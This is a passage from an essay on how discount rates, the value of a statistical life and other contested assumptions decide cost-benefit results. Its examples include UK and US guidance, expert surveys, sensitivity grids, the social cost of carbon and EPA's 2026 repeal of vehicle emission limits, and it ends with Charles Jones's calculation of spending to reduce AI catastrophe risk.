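The UK Treasury's Green Book derives its rate differently, and Cordes cites it as an example of the Ramsey approach. It adds 1.5% for time preference to 2% growth multiplied by an η of 1, which gives 3.5%. About 1 percentage point of the time preference covers the risk that a catastrophe or other upheaval will wipe out or transform a project's benefits, and only 0.5 points discount benefits because they come later. Stern's time preference rate was 0.1%, all of it for the risk of extinction.

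The Green Book's 3.5% discount rate falls over time, first to 3% after 30 years, so preventing £1 million of damage in a century is worth about £51,000 today, close to what a constant 3% gives. For health and lives saved, the rate starts at 1.5% because the Treasury leaves out the growth term. A health benefit worth £1 million in 30 years is worth about £640,000 today, while £1 million of avoided repairs in the same year is worth £356,000. An AI model that applied 3.5% to everything in a British analysis would undervalue future health by the Treasury's standard.

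In 2021 the Treasury considered a lower rate for environmental effects as well but decided against it. Analysts can still allow for nature becoming scarcer by raising its price over time, as Sterner and Persson did.

### When the default changes after an election

An AI model that follows official defaults will change its answer when a new government changes them. Suppose a measure costs $300,000 and will prevent $1 million of damage in 50 years. Under the 2023 Circular the benefit was worth about $372,000, so the measure passed. Under the 2003 edition the same benefit is worth $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%, so the measure fails at either rate.

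Whether a model is wrong to use official values depends on what the user asked. An agency that wants to know whether a rule meets federal guidance needs an answer that changes with the guidance, just as an accountant's answer changes with the tax code. But if a user asks whether a measure is worth doing, official defaults can't settle the question, and a model that has only applied them is wrong to answer that "the benefits do not justify the costs."

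The argument that elections are the proper way to change a contested value has some force, particularly when the alternative is a value chosen by a company that trains AI models. But people who will live with damage in 2126 have no vote. The recent changes also involved very different amounts of public debate. OMB spent seven months on comments and reviews in 2023, while the 2025 reversal came by executive order. EDGI reports that experts think the law requires peer review for such guidance, and that almost ten months later the administration had not called for any.

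The revised edition was not politically neutral either. Viscusi notes that its changes made it easier to pass regulations, and he thinks any Republican administration would have revoked it. Administrations of both parties had used the 2003 edition for two decades, which is a kind of endorsement. In both 2023 and 2025, the new rates suited the regulatory goals of the administration in office.

Deference has another drawback if many people rely on the same few AI models. Economists outside government can now use their own discount rates, and their analyses provide a check on official ones. If their software adopts the official default automatically, a change in the official rate would also change the critics' results, and some critics wouldn't notice. A model that copied EPA's current practice would also leave out the money value of most health gains from cleaner air, and readers are less likely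 to notice a missing benefit than an unusual discount rate.

The rule works best for people who have to follow the guidance. Everyone else needs at least to be told plainly that the conclusion depends on a default that changed in 2025, and preferably to see the result under the previous default.

### Asking the experts

Expert surveys offer a default that no single government controls. Martin Weitzman ran the best-known one for *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He asked economists which real discount rate they would use for projects to limit climate change, and wanted their considered professional judgement rather than a calculation. The 2,160 answers, from 48 countries, had a mean of just under 4%, a median of 3% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A few were negative, and others were above 20%.

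For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed a narrower group of just over 200 experts, chosen because they had published on discounting in leading economics journals. The median recommendation was 2% and the average about 2.3%, with answers from 0% to 10%. The researchers also asked for the lowest and highest rates each expert could accept. More than three quarters could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

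The range of acceptable rates is probably more useful to a government than the median. An official needs a rate that most informed people can accept, and 2% comes close to that, while 7% does not seem to.

Drupp and his colleagues also asked the experts about the parts of the Ramsey equation. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5%, and the average was 1.1%. Putting the average answers into the equation (1.1% for δ, 1.35 for η and 1.7% for growth) gives 3.4%, well above the 2.3% that the experts recommended on average. Most of them evidently weren't using the simple equation to choose a rate. An AI model that calculates r from this survey's values for δ and η will therefore get a different answer from one that uses the recommended rate directly, even though both rely on the same experts.

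The median discount rate in surveys of economists fell from 3% in 2001 to 2% in 2018, partly perhaps because interest rates had fallen and partly because the two surveys asked different people. Choosing whom to ask is a judgement about whose opinion counts. Economists who publish on discounting know the evidence best, but voters can't remove them, and they have no special authority on how much to care about strangers born in 2200.

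### Why averaging makes the rate fall

Weitzman averaged the discount factors, which are the present values of a dollar at each rate, rather than the answers themselves. This produces a discount rate that is lower for years further in the future. Suppose 1% and 7% are equally likely to be the right rate. The table shows the present value of $1 million at each.

| Years ahead | At 1% | At 7% | Average of the two values | Constant rate that gives this average |
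|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $1,150 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $137,000 | $1.33 | $68,000 | 1.35% |

At 4%, the average of the two rates, the $1 million a century from now would be worth only $19,800 today. The 7% case adds almost nothing to the average value over that period, so that average value is close to half of the 1% value. Halving a value changes the equivalent yearly rate a lot over 10 years but only a little over 200, so the equivalent rate approaches 1% as the horizon lengthens.

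Weitzman applied this method to the survey answers and recommended about 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300, and zero after that. Uncertainty about future rates is also the usual argument for the stepped rates in the Green Book and the long-term rates in the withdrawn Circular A-4.

The argument holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate could be 1% or 7% in any year, independently of the year before, the equivalent rate would stay at about 3.9% however far ahead the payoff was. The result also depends on what the analyst averages. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%, or $435 on average, which implies a yearly return of 6.3%. In 2004 the French economist Christian Gollier pointed out the puzzle that the same beliefs about the two possible rates seem to justify both a falling rate and a rising one. He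 and Weitzman resolved it in 2010 by allowing for how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each case. With that adjustment, the rate falls towards its lowest possible value when the uncertainty is permanent.

### Whether disagreement is a kind of uncertainty

All of this assumes that one rate is correct and nobody yet knows which. That is reasonable if r is the future return on capital, because we will eventually learn whether it was closer to 1% or 7%. But Weitzman's probabilities were the shares of economists who gave each answer, and a spread of opinions is not the same as uncertainty about a fact.

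If the economists were all estimating the same fact, their errors should partly cancel out. With 2,160 independent, unbiased estimates and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average would be accurate to within about 0.1 points, leaving almost no uncertainty to push the rate down. Real estimates aren't independent, because economists use the same data and learn from each other, but pooling them should still reduce the uncertainty. Freeman and Groom argued in *Positively Gamma Discounting* (2015) that when experts are forecasting, the rate should fall much more slowly than Weitzman's does.

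If the economists instead disagree about how much future people should count, the average of their discount factors is a compromise between their views, not an expected value. Someone unsure what morality requires might still give each view some chance of being correct and average the factors as Weitzman did. But that approach is contested in moral philosophy, and a government that adopts it should say so.

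The method used to combine the experts' rates makes a great difference. Suppose 99 experts on a panel of 100 choose 7% and one chooses 1%. If the analyst averages their discount factors, the equivalent rate over a century is about 5.5%, and the one dissenter accounts for 76% of the value given to the future. Over 500 years the rate falls to 1.9%. Taking the median gives 7% at every horizon and gives the dissenter no influence. Some people will welcome the dissenter's influence under averaging because it protects future generations, but it results from compounding rather than from a decision by the panel.

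## Showing the result under many values

If an analyst uses a government default or an expert average, the reader gets a rate that somebody else chose. The analyst can instead calculate a policy's worth under each of the main values, report all the results and recommend none of them. The reader, who may be a minister, a judge or a voter, then decides which value to use.

### The analyst as broker

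The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls this role the honest broker of policy alternatives. An honest broker clarifies or adds to a decision-maker's options, while an issue advocate tries to narrow them, often to one. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which lists the flights and leaves the traveller to choose. He accepts open advocacy but objects to stealth advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific finding. An analysis that announces a large net benefit and mentions its discount rate only in an appendix can have the same effect, even if its author has no political aim.

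In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) make a related proposal for how expert reports on the environment can be useful to governments without telling them what to do. They reject the usual division of labour, in which politicians set goals and experts find the best means, because people often learn how much a goal matters to them only when they see what reaching it involves. For example, if the cheapest way to limit warming to 2°C needs vast plantations of energy crops, which push up food prices, some supporters of the target may want to relax it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want experts to describe several routes, with their side effects, and leave the choice to public debate.

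Koopmans warned against choosing δ, the rate of pure time preference, before knowing what it implies. The same applies to a discount rate. A reader who chose 7% because it is official may reconsider after seeing what it implies.

### One programme, several answers

Suppose a government could spend $2 billion now to remove a slow-acting carcinogen from old water pipes. The work would prevent 20 deaths a year, starting in year 21 and ending in year 50. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefits are $200 million a year for 30 years. Discounted to today, they are worth $3.01 billion at 2%, $2.17 billion at 3% and $0.64 billion at 7%. The programme therefore passes easily at 2%, passes narrowly at 3% and fails badly at 7%.

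Analysts usually explore such differences with a sensitivity analysis. Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, describes this as varying the parameters that seem crucial and looking harder at any that change the result a lot. Most analysts vary one input at a time, which can mislead. From a starting point of 2% and $10 million, raising only the rate to 3% still leaves a net gain of $0.17 billion, and lowering only the VSL to $7 million leaves a gain of $0.11 billion. The analyst may therefore call the result robust. But the analyst never tried 3% and $7 million together, and an official who prefers those values faces a loss of $0.48 billion.

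A grid of both inputs reveals the problem. Each cell gives the net present value in billions of dollars.

| VSL | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | −1.10 | −1.35 | −1.81 |
| $7 million | +0.11 | −0.48 | −1.55 |
| $10 million | +1.01 | +0.17 | −1.36 |
| $13.7 million | +2.13 | +0.97 | −1.12 |
| Break-even VSL | $6.6 million | $9.2 million | $31.2 million |

The share of combinations that one-at-a-time tests miss grows quickly with the number of inputs. The combinations can be pictured as points in a box with one dimension for each input. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest ball that fits in the box, so the space outside it goes unexplored. That ball fills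 about half of the box with three inputs but only 0.25% with ten. In the journal version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined did not explore their inputs properly.

### Break-even values

For the last row of the grid, the analyst calculates the lowest VSL at which the programme's benefits cover its costs, instead of choosing a VSL in advance. A reader then only has to decide whether preventing a death is worth more or less than that amount.

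At 7%, the VSL would have to exceed $31.2 million for the programme's benefits to outweigh its costs. That is more than twice the figure the Department of Transportation uses, so almost anyone who accepts 7% should reject the programme. At 2%, the threshold falls to $6.6 million, which is less than either the Department of Transportation or EPA uses but still more than double the roughly $3 million that results from the largest correction for publication bias. Before any discounting, the programme costs $3.3 million for each death it prevents. Someone who believes the $3 million figure should therefore reject the programme at every discount rate from zero upwards, so the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus doesn't affect their decision.

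A break-even value still depends on the inputs the analyst holds fixed. If the pipes cost 25% more than planned, the break-even VSL at a 3% discount rate rises from $9.2 million to $11.5 million.

### Varying everything at once

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. In conference slides, Saltelli (2016) divides the work into six steps: choose one output, discuss which inputs may matter, agree on a range and distribution for each, draw many combinations, run the model on all of them, and measure both the output's uncertainty and each input's contribution to it. He wants people outside the modelling team to join in the second and third steps.

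For the pipe programme, let the discount rate be 2%, 3% or 7%, the VSL $3 million, $10 million or $13.7 million, and the number of deaths prevented 15, 20 or 25 a year. With equal weight on each value, there are 27 combinations. The net present value runs from a loss of $1.9 billion to a gain of $3.2 billion, and the programme passes in 11 of the 27 cases. The influence of an input x on the net present value is then:

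S = Var(E[NPV | x]) / Var(NPV)

To calculate S, the analyst fixes x at each of its values, averages the net present value over all the other inputs, and measures how much those averages vary relative to all the results. Here the discount rate accounts for 40% of the variation, the VSL for 39% and the number of deaths for 7%. The remaining 14% comes from interactions between inputs, mainly because a higher VSL adds far more to the net present value at a 2% discount rate than at 7%.

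These percentages depend on the range of values tested. If the analyst drops the 7% discount rate and keeps only 2% and 3%, the discount rate's share falls from 40% to 8%.

It would also be wrong to report 11 cases out of 27 as a 41% chance that the programme is worthwhile. The discount rates in this exercise reflect disagreement more than uncertainty about a fact, and the analyst chose the equal weights. It is better to run the random draws on costs, deaths and other empirical inputs separately for each set of values, and to report one spread of results per set. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012), a paper on the use of models in policy, recommends the opposite, a single analysis in which the scenario is one more input. That approach is good for finding out which inputs matter, but it is less useful for deciding whether to support the programme.

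### Keeping values in coherent sets

An analyst who takes the discount rate from the market chooses δ and η together to match one observed return, so varying them separately produces combinations that neither side of the dispute accepts. The table uses growth of 2% a year and a VSL that starts at $10 million.

| Combination | δ | η | Discount rate | Benefits if the VSL stays fixed | Benefits if the VSL rises with income |
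|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $2.92 billion | $5.80 billion |
| Nordhaus's starting point in 2006 | 3% | 1 | 5% | $1.16 billion | $2.21 billion |
| Near-zero δ, with η matched to a 5% return | 0.1% | 2.45 | 5% | $1.16 billion | $2.21 billion |
| High δ and high η | 3% | 2.45 | 7.9% | $0.50 billion | $0.92 billion |

The bottom row combines the higher figure for each parameter and gives a rate of 7.9%, far above the 5% return that Nordhaus was trying to match. Listing it as an equal alternative would make the case against the programme look more widely accepted than it is. An analyst may still include it, but should say whose view it represents, if anyone's.

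The last column treats growth consistently. Growth raises the discount rate, but it also makes people willing to pay more for safety. An analyst who includes growth in the discount rate but not in the VSL counts it only against the programme. If the VSL rises in step with income, the programme passes even at Nordhaus's 5%. How fast the VSL rises is an empirical question. A coherent set of assumptions therefore has to cover δ, η, the growth forecast and the treatment of the VSL.

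### What an AI-written analysis should carry

An AI model can run hundreds of these calculations in seconds, so effort is no longer a good reason to report just one. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a brief that draws on a webinar at Stellenbosch University, asks policymakers to disclose where and how they used a model, and to disclose more when it contributed to the substance of a policy than when it only improved the wording. The choice of a discount rate is a matter of substance, but a note that "AI assisted with the economic analysis" leaves out which rate the model chose and what the result would have been with another.

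A parameter register does. For the pipe programme, it could look like this, with each break-even calculated while the other inputs stay the same.

| Parameter | Value | Type | Source | Main alternatives, and who holds them | Programme fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% | largely normative | OMB's 2003 guidance, reinstated in 2025 | 7% (same guidance); 2% (withdrawn 2023 guidance, and the median expert in 2018); 1.4% (Stern) | above 3.25% |
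| VSL | $10 million | measured, but its use is a judgement | round figure for illustration | $3 million (after the largest correction for publication bias); $12 million (Kniesner and Viscusi); $13.7 million (Department of Transportation) | below $9.2 million |
| Weight of an older person's death | same as anyone's | normative | usual practice of US agencies | less for people over 70 (an estimate EPA abandoned in 2003) | average weight below 92% |
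| Deaths prevented | 20 a year | empirical | health forecast | 15 to 25 a year (invented range) | below 18.4 a year |
| Cost | $2 billion | empirical | engineers' estimate | $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion (invented range) | above $2.17 billion |

As in the third row, the register should also cover decisions about whose losses count and which effects to leave out, which are easy to overlook because they contain no obvious number. OMB's 2023 guidance generally asked for a separate estimate for US citizens and residents when an agency's main analysis counted effects worldwide, but OMB declined to require both in every case because some extra estimates would not be worth producing. That is a fair limit on calculation, but the agency can still record in one line whose losses it counted.

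Some assumptions are hard to find because they are built into numbers that the analyst took from somewhere else. Saltelli and colleagues (2012) describe a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause about half a case of childhood leukaemia a year. A team that went "assumption hunting" in the calculation found 35, some of which the original report had not stated. A workshop of experts, including some from the institute that made the estimate, then ranked them. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The top-ranked one was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the health ministry had told the institute to take for granted.

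A register of 35 rows would overwhelm most readers. The Dutch team scored each assumption for its influence on the result and for its "pedigree", a rating of the evidence and methods behind it. An AI model could order its register the same way, with inputs that have strong influence and weak support at the top. The register should label δ as a judgement instead of giving it a low score for evidence, which would wrongly suggest that more research is needed.

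The summary should open with whatever conclusion holds across the defensible range. No verdict on the pipe programme alone does, so an honest broker can look for another option. Suppose engineers could treat only the worst pipes for $1.2 billion, preventing 10 deaths a year in years 1 to 30. At a VSL of $10 million, this smaller programme has a net gain of $1.04 billion at a 2% discount rate, $0.76 billion at 3% and $0.04 billion at 7%, and it beats the larger programme at all three rates. The broker can therefore open the summary with the finding that the smaller programme passes at all three rates if preventing a death is worth at least $9.7 million, and then explain that the larger programme prevents twice as many deaths in total but comes out ahead only at rates just under 2% or lower.

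Finally, the reader needs a way to change the inputs. The calculation for the larger programme fits on one line:

NPV = D × VSL × [(1 + r)⁻²⁰ − (1 + r)⁻⁵⁰] / r − C

D is the number of deaths prevented each year and C is the cost. With a spreadsheet or short program containing this formula, a reader can replace 3% with 7% and be sure that nothing else has changed. A chatbot asked to redo the analysis at 7% may write a new calculation with different inputs. Having the spreadsheet or program also makes the rest of the analysis easier to check.

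### Who sets the bounds

When an analysis shows results for a range of values, the choice of endpoints can decide the conclusion. More than nine in ten of the discounting experts surveyed in 2018 could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. At a VSL of $10 million, the larger programme passes at every rate in that range, so an analyst could truthfully call the conclusion robust. It is not robust if the range is 3% to 7%, the two rates in current US guidance. Edenhofer and Kowarsch concede the general point, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

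Analysts can also shape a range on purpose. Saltelli and his co-authors accuse both sides of the Stern dispute of taking highly uncertain numbers such as discount rates at face value, and so appearing to use models to support positions they already held. Others exaggerate uncertainty to prevent action, as tobacco companies did over the health effects of smoking. The economist Edward Leamer proposed judging a result by whether the range of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting range of conclusions is "narrow enough to be useful". This standard is sensible, but people who disagree about discounting will also disagree about which ranges are credible.

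Break-even values answer much of the objection, because they need no bounds. The programme fails at any rate above 3.25%, whether or not the analyst thinks 7% is reasonable. Where bounds are still needed, an analyst can announce a rule for choosing them before calculating anything, such as including every rate that a national government has adopted or a peer-reviewed paper has defended. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would let policymakers and others with a stake in the decision help choose the alternatives. Pielke thinks individuals rarely make good honest brokers, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he prefers committees. An AI model working alone has the same weaknesses, and a rule that others wrote in advance would at least limit them.

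Showing the result under many values doesn't completely remove the analyst's influence, because someone still has to think of options such as the smaller pipe programme and set the bounds on the values. But using a single discount rate also sets bounds, since it limits the range to one value.

### Readers keep the number they are shown

Most readers may not change an input even when they can. A meta-analysis cited in *Framing the Default* found that people are more likely to choose an option when it is the default, with an average effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. The review *Social Care Insurance* describes an American study in which 86% of employees were in the company pension plan a year after joining if the employer had enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% if they had to sign up. If an AI-written analysis opens with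 a 3% discount rate, many readers will treat the result at 3% as the answer, even if sliders let them change the rate.

Readers' tendency to keep the default values is a serious problem for an interactive tool. *Framing the Default* lists three explanations: changing the option takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and they tend to prefer things as they are. The analyst can weaken the first two by showing the main results side by side, so that readers can compare them without effort, and by naming who recommends the values behind each. For example, "OMB's 2003 guidance: passes at 3%, fails at 7%" doesn't make either rate look like the tool's own advice. The analyst could also ask readers to pick a set of values before seeing any total, although people with no view on δ might then choose at random.

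Defaults can also help. *Social Care Insurance* describes an experiment in which people choosing health insurance did better when the website had preselected the most cost-effective plan. The designers of that experiment knew the right answer. Estimating a cost is closer to that case than choosing δ is, so an analysis can reasonably preselect its best cost forecast while giving several discount rates equal prominence.

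### Each side can pick its number

If the result is a range from a $1.9 billion loss to a $3.2 billion gain, supporters of the programme can quote the top and opponents the bottom. Experiments suggest that people read ranges in this selective way. In two studies, *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found that readers' motives and worldviews affected which values within an ambiguous range they thought most likely. Being good with numbers did not remove the effect, but explaining how to read the range correctly reduced it. Earlier work by the same group, *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015), found that people differ a great deal in how they imagine the values spread between two endpoints.

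An analyst should never print "−$1.9 billion to +$3.2 billion" without explanation. The grid is better because it shows the assumptions behind each result. A reader can still prefer the top right cell, but only by accepting a 7% discount rate and a VSL of $3 million.

Officials may also fear that showing a range will reduce the public's trust in them, but the evidence is mildly reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments in which stating uncertainty lowered trust in a number only slightly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes results in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* adds that it remains unclear whether people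 notice how wide a range is. But these experiments mostly concerned uncertain facts. Readers might react differently to a table whose columns give different weights to future people, and they could reasonably wonder why the experts haven't settled on one.

The timing of a sensitivity analysis probably matters too. Stern's came only after the Review, and Yohe writes that it did nothing to calm the critics. Saltelli and his co-authors advise modellers to find their sensitive assumptions before an opponent does, because a conclusion is hard to defend once someone else has shown how easily it changes.

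Letting each side pick its number also has the advantage of making the choice public. Opponents can ask a minister who rejects the pipe programme at 7% why the same government approved a dam at 3%. They can't easily do that if each analysis gives a single total and mentions the rate only in an appendix.

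## When values decide the result and when facts do

The invented pipe programme passes at a discount rate of 2% and fails at 7%, but anyone can invent such an example. Real policies are a better guide to how often a contested value reverses a conclusion. For example, two US administrations analysed some of the same climate rules and came to opposite results.

### The price of a ton of carbon

The discount rate has a large effect on the social cost of carbon, because a ton of CO2 emitted today warms the planet for centuries and most of the damage comes late. In December 2023 the EPA published new estimates for a ton emitted in 2020: $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the estimate.

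EPA's estimates of the social cost of carbon replaced those of the Interagency Working Group, a team of federal agencies whose central estimate was $51 at a 3% discount rate. EPA's figure of $190 is almost four times as high, which supporters can attribute to better science and critics to a lower discount rate. Both sets of estimates include a figure at 2.5%, so the effect of the discount rate can be separated from that of the science.

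| Step | Cost per ton | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group's estimates, rate cut from 3% to 2.5% | $51 to $76 | 1.5 |
| Rate stays at 2.5%, EPA's newer climate and damage research | $76 to $120 | 1.6 |
| EPA's estimates, rate cut from 2.5% to 2% | $120 to $190 | 1.6 |

The lower rate accounts for a factor of about 2.4 and the newer research for about 1.6. The split is approximate because EPA also let its discount rate vary with future growth.

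Richard Tol found a wider gap in a 2023 meta-analysis, *Social cost of carbon estimates have increased over time*. Over about ten years, estimates rose from $9 to $40 a ton at a high discount rate and from $122 to $525 at a low one. Switching from the high rate to the low one therefore raises the estimates about 13-fold, compared with a little over fourfold from a decade of research.

Whether the discount rate changes the result depends on what the policy costs. A measure that cuts emissions for $40 a ton passes under all of EPA's figures and the Working Group's $51. A measure that costs $150 a ton passes at a 2% rate and fails at 2.5%, even if everyone agrees on the climate science.

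### Three rules that pass either way

In *How Updated Climate-Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* (2023), Matsushima and Sarinsky recalculated the cost-benefit analyses of three proposed federal rules for the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University. They cut the discount rate from 3% to 2%, replaced the Working Group's carbon values with EPA's new ones, and changed nothing else. Sarinsky had also co-written a letter in the journal *Science* supporting the lower rate. The table gives net benefits.

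| Proposed rule | Agency's figure | Only the 2% rate | Only the new carbon values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, vehicle emissions | $1.6 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| EPA, power plants | $85 billion | $116 billion | $167 billion | $207 billion |
| Department of Transportation, fuel economy | $47 billion | $54 billion | $179 billion | $187 billion |

The new carbon values already include a lower discount rate, since EPA's central figure uses 2%. An AI model would therefore be wrong to describe the fourth column as the effect of better climate science. Outside the carbon values, cutting the rate adds only 16% to 36%, because benefits such as fuel savings start soon after the costs.

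None of the three conclusions changes, but this is a weak test because the rules already passed at 3% and both updates raise the benefits. EPA's analysis of a stricter version of the vehicle rule is more informative because it used eight combinations of discount rates and carbon values, some of them much less favourable. Net benefits ranged from $660 billion to $2.5 trillion, so that version passed under all eight.

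The values did affect how strict a rule seemed worth adopting. The strictest fuel-economy option was worth only about $4.5 billion more than the department's proposal with the agency's figures, but $171 billion more with the updated ones. It would be much harder to justify giving up the larger amount for other reasons.

### The same standards two years later

EPA estimated the net benefit of its final 2024 standards for cars and light trucks at $2 trillion. In February 2026 it repealed its greenhouse gas limits for all road vehicles, and officials said this would save Americans $1.3 trillion. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (FactCheck.org, 2026) explains that this is a gross figure. It adds $1.1 trillion saved on cheaper vehicles to $200 billion saved on chargers that nobody would need to buy, and leaves out what drivers would pay for extra fuel and maintenance.

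EPA's 2024 and 2026 analyses are hard to compare because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes, EPA put a money value on climate and health effects only in 2024. But even without those effects, EPA found in 2024 that the standards had net benefits of $62 billion. Leaving out climate and health effects therefore cannot by itself explain why the repeal looked like a gain in 2026.

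EPA ran four scenarios for the repeal. The first uses official fuel price forecasts and counts fuel costs over each vehicle's whole life. The second assumes cheaper oil, at $47 a barrel. The third and fourth repeat these but count only the first two and a half years of fuel costs. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the highest and lowest results at each discount rate.

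| Scenario | Net savings from repeal at 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Official fuel prices, lifetime fuel costs | −$180 billion | $89 billion |
| Cheap oil, two and a half years of fuel costs | $920 billion | $680 billion |

In the first scenario, the discount rate alone determines the outcome. Repeal makes cars cheaper now and fuel bills higher later, so a higher rate favours it. Moving from 3% to 7% improves the result by $269 billion. But the fuel assumptions change the result by $1.1 trillion at 3% and $591 billion at 7%, two to four times as much.

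Former EPA officials told Bloomberg News that the first scenario is closest to how the agency previously analysed such rules. EPA's press secretary, Brigit Hirsch, warned against "cherry-picking one projected scenario out of many", according to the Daily Herald. The warning is reasonable, but it also applies to the $1.3 trillion, which is not the net result of any scenario.

### Two and a half years of fuel

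The limit of two and a half years comes from some studies suggesting that car buyers will pay extra for only about that many years of fuel savings. One argument for taking this evidence seriously is that buyers who turn down an efficient car that would pay for itself may do so because it lacks something they want, such as power or towing capacity, and the analysis has missed that loss.

But drivers keep paying for fuel after the first two and a half years. If a car saves the same amount of fuel every year for 15 years, those first years account for only about 20% of the value of the savings at a 3% discount rate. Ignoring the later savings has about the same effect as discounting all the savings at 40% a year, and no economist on either side of the Stern dispute proposed a rate close to that.

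Kenneth Gillingham, a Yale economist who has studied fuel economy, told FactCheck.org that the approach was "simply incorrect". EPA said that commenters had disagreed about how many years to count, and that its scenarios gave "reasonable bounds". It also acknowledged a comment that the limit makes no sense for heavy trucks, because trucking businesses do consider fuel costs when buying.

### Correcting the facts

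In *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, published in Science, a dozen researchers corrected EPA's treatment of fuel savings, the price of technology and how far people drive, according to *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The corrections lowered the estimated benefit of repeal by $1.5 trillion, to a loss of $670 billion.

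The largest dispute is probably over fuel. The researchers say EPA credited car buyers with only 23 cents of each dollar of fuel savings, which is close to the 20 cents in the example above. They also criticise how EPA estimated the effects of efficiency improvements on vehicle prices and of fuel prices on driving. Some of their criticism also applies to the Biden administration's analysis.

Their conclusion does not depend on the value of a ton of carbon. Antonio Bento, one of the researchers, said that even without the environmental debate "the economic case for the rollback of the standards still falls apart". Jason Schwartz, who was not involved, thought any one of the errors was enough to change the sign of the result. He works at the Institute for Policy Integrity, which had already criticised the repeal.

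The $1.5 trillion is easy to misread because it is the change from a gain of about $830 billion, near the top of EPA's range, to a loss of $670 billion. The corrections reverse the results that EPA publicised, but EPA's first scenario already showed a loss of $180 billion, and the change from there is only $490 billion.

EPA stood by its analysis and told the Associated Press that it had used established models, updated for changes since 2024 such as weaker demand for electric cars and new fuel-price forecasts. It also refused to "push an EV mandate" on the public "based on facially implausible projections". Updating the forecasts was fair. The 2024 ones were out of date because Congress had ended the tax credits for electric cars, and Resources for the Future agrees that such updates are standard practice. But weaker demand for electric cars doesn't explain why a dollar of fuel should count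 as 23 cents.

Evidence can narrow most of these disputes. Researchers can measure what efficient engines cost, how much further people drive when fuel is cheap, and whether buyers give up anything when they choose an efficient car. But the answers may not change the policy. EPA based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act and wrote that it had not relied on the cost-benefit analysis to justify it.

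### Effects that count as zero

EPA forecast that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gases by 2055 but did not put a dollar value on them. In 2024 it had valued the climate benefit of avoiding 7.2 billion tons at $1.6 trillion, or about $220 a ton after discounting. At that price, the extra emissions would do about $1.8 trillion of damage, twice the savings in EPA's most favourable scenario.

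A reader who accepts that scenario has to choose a carbon value before deciding about the repeal. The savings disappear if the discounted damage exceeds about $110 a ton. Scaling the 2024 value down in proportion to the Working Group's $51 gives about $60 a ton, and at that value the repeal still comes out ahead. The discount rate therefore decides the outcome, but only for readers who accept EPA's assumptions about fuel.

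For air pollution, the official figure and the outside estimates also differ widely. Resources for the Future used a model of how emissions spread to estimate that the vehicle and power plant repeals would cause $780 billion in lost health benefits, with most of the harm in the Midwest and East. It also forecast 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, a figure that seems to include a further weakening of vehicle limits that EPA has only announced. EPA called the vehicle repeal's effect on these pollutants "marginal and incidental".

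For the power plant standards, which EPA repealed in September, the lost health benefits alone are more than double the savings the agency expects. If the VSL were cut in half, the two would be roughly equal. The largest correction for publication bias, which cuts the VSL by 70% to 80%, would make the health benefits smaller than the savings.

Adding the climate damage makes the conclusion much harder to reverse. Resources for the Future estimates that the lost benefits of both repeals together are more than five times the savings, so defending the repeals by changing values requires removing at least 80% of the lost benefits. Using EPA's carbon value at a 2.5% discount rate instead of 2% would remove only about a third of the climate part, while leaving out both effects would remove all of the lost benefits.

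### Spending to prevent an AI catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the VSL to estimate what share of GDP a country should spend each year to make a deadly AI catastrophe less likely. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations. It assumes that a 1% risk arrives at a single moment ten years from now and that spending could halve it.

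Jones starts with a VSL of $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The average person in the model has 40 years left to live, and 30 after the ten years have passed, so the figure falls to 135. The best level of spending, s, then solves this equation:

e^(as) = a × p × β × V × (1 − s)²

Here a (6.9 in the main case) measures how well the spending works, p (0.5%) is the risk that spending could remove, β (0.90) discounts for the ten-year wait, and V is the 135. The last term applies an η of 2 to what people have left to live on. The left side rises with s and the right side falls, and they are equal when s is 15.8% of GDP a year.

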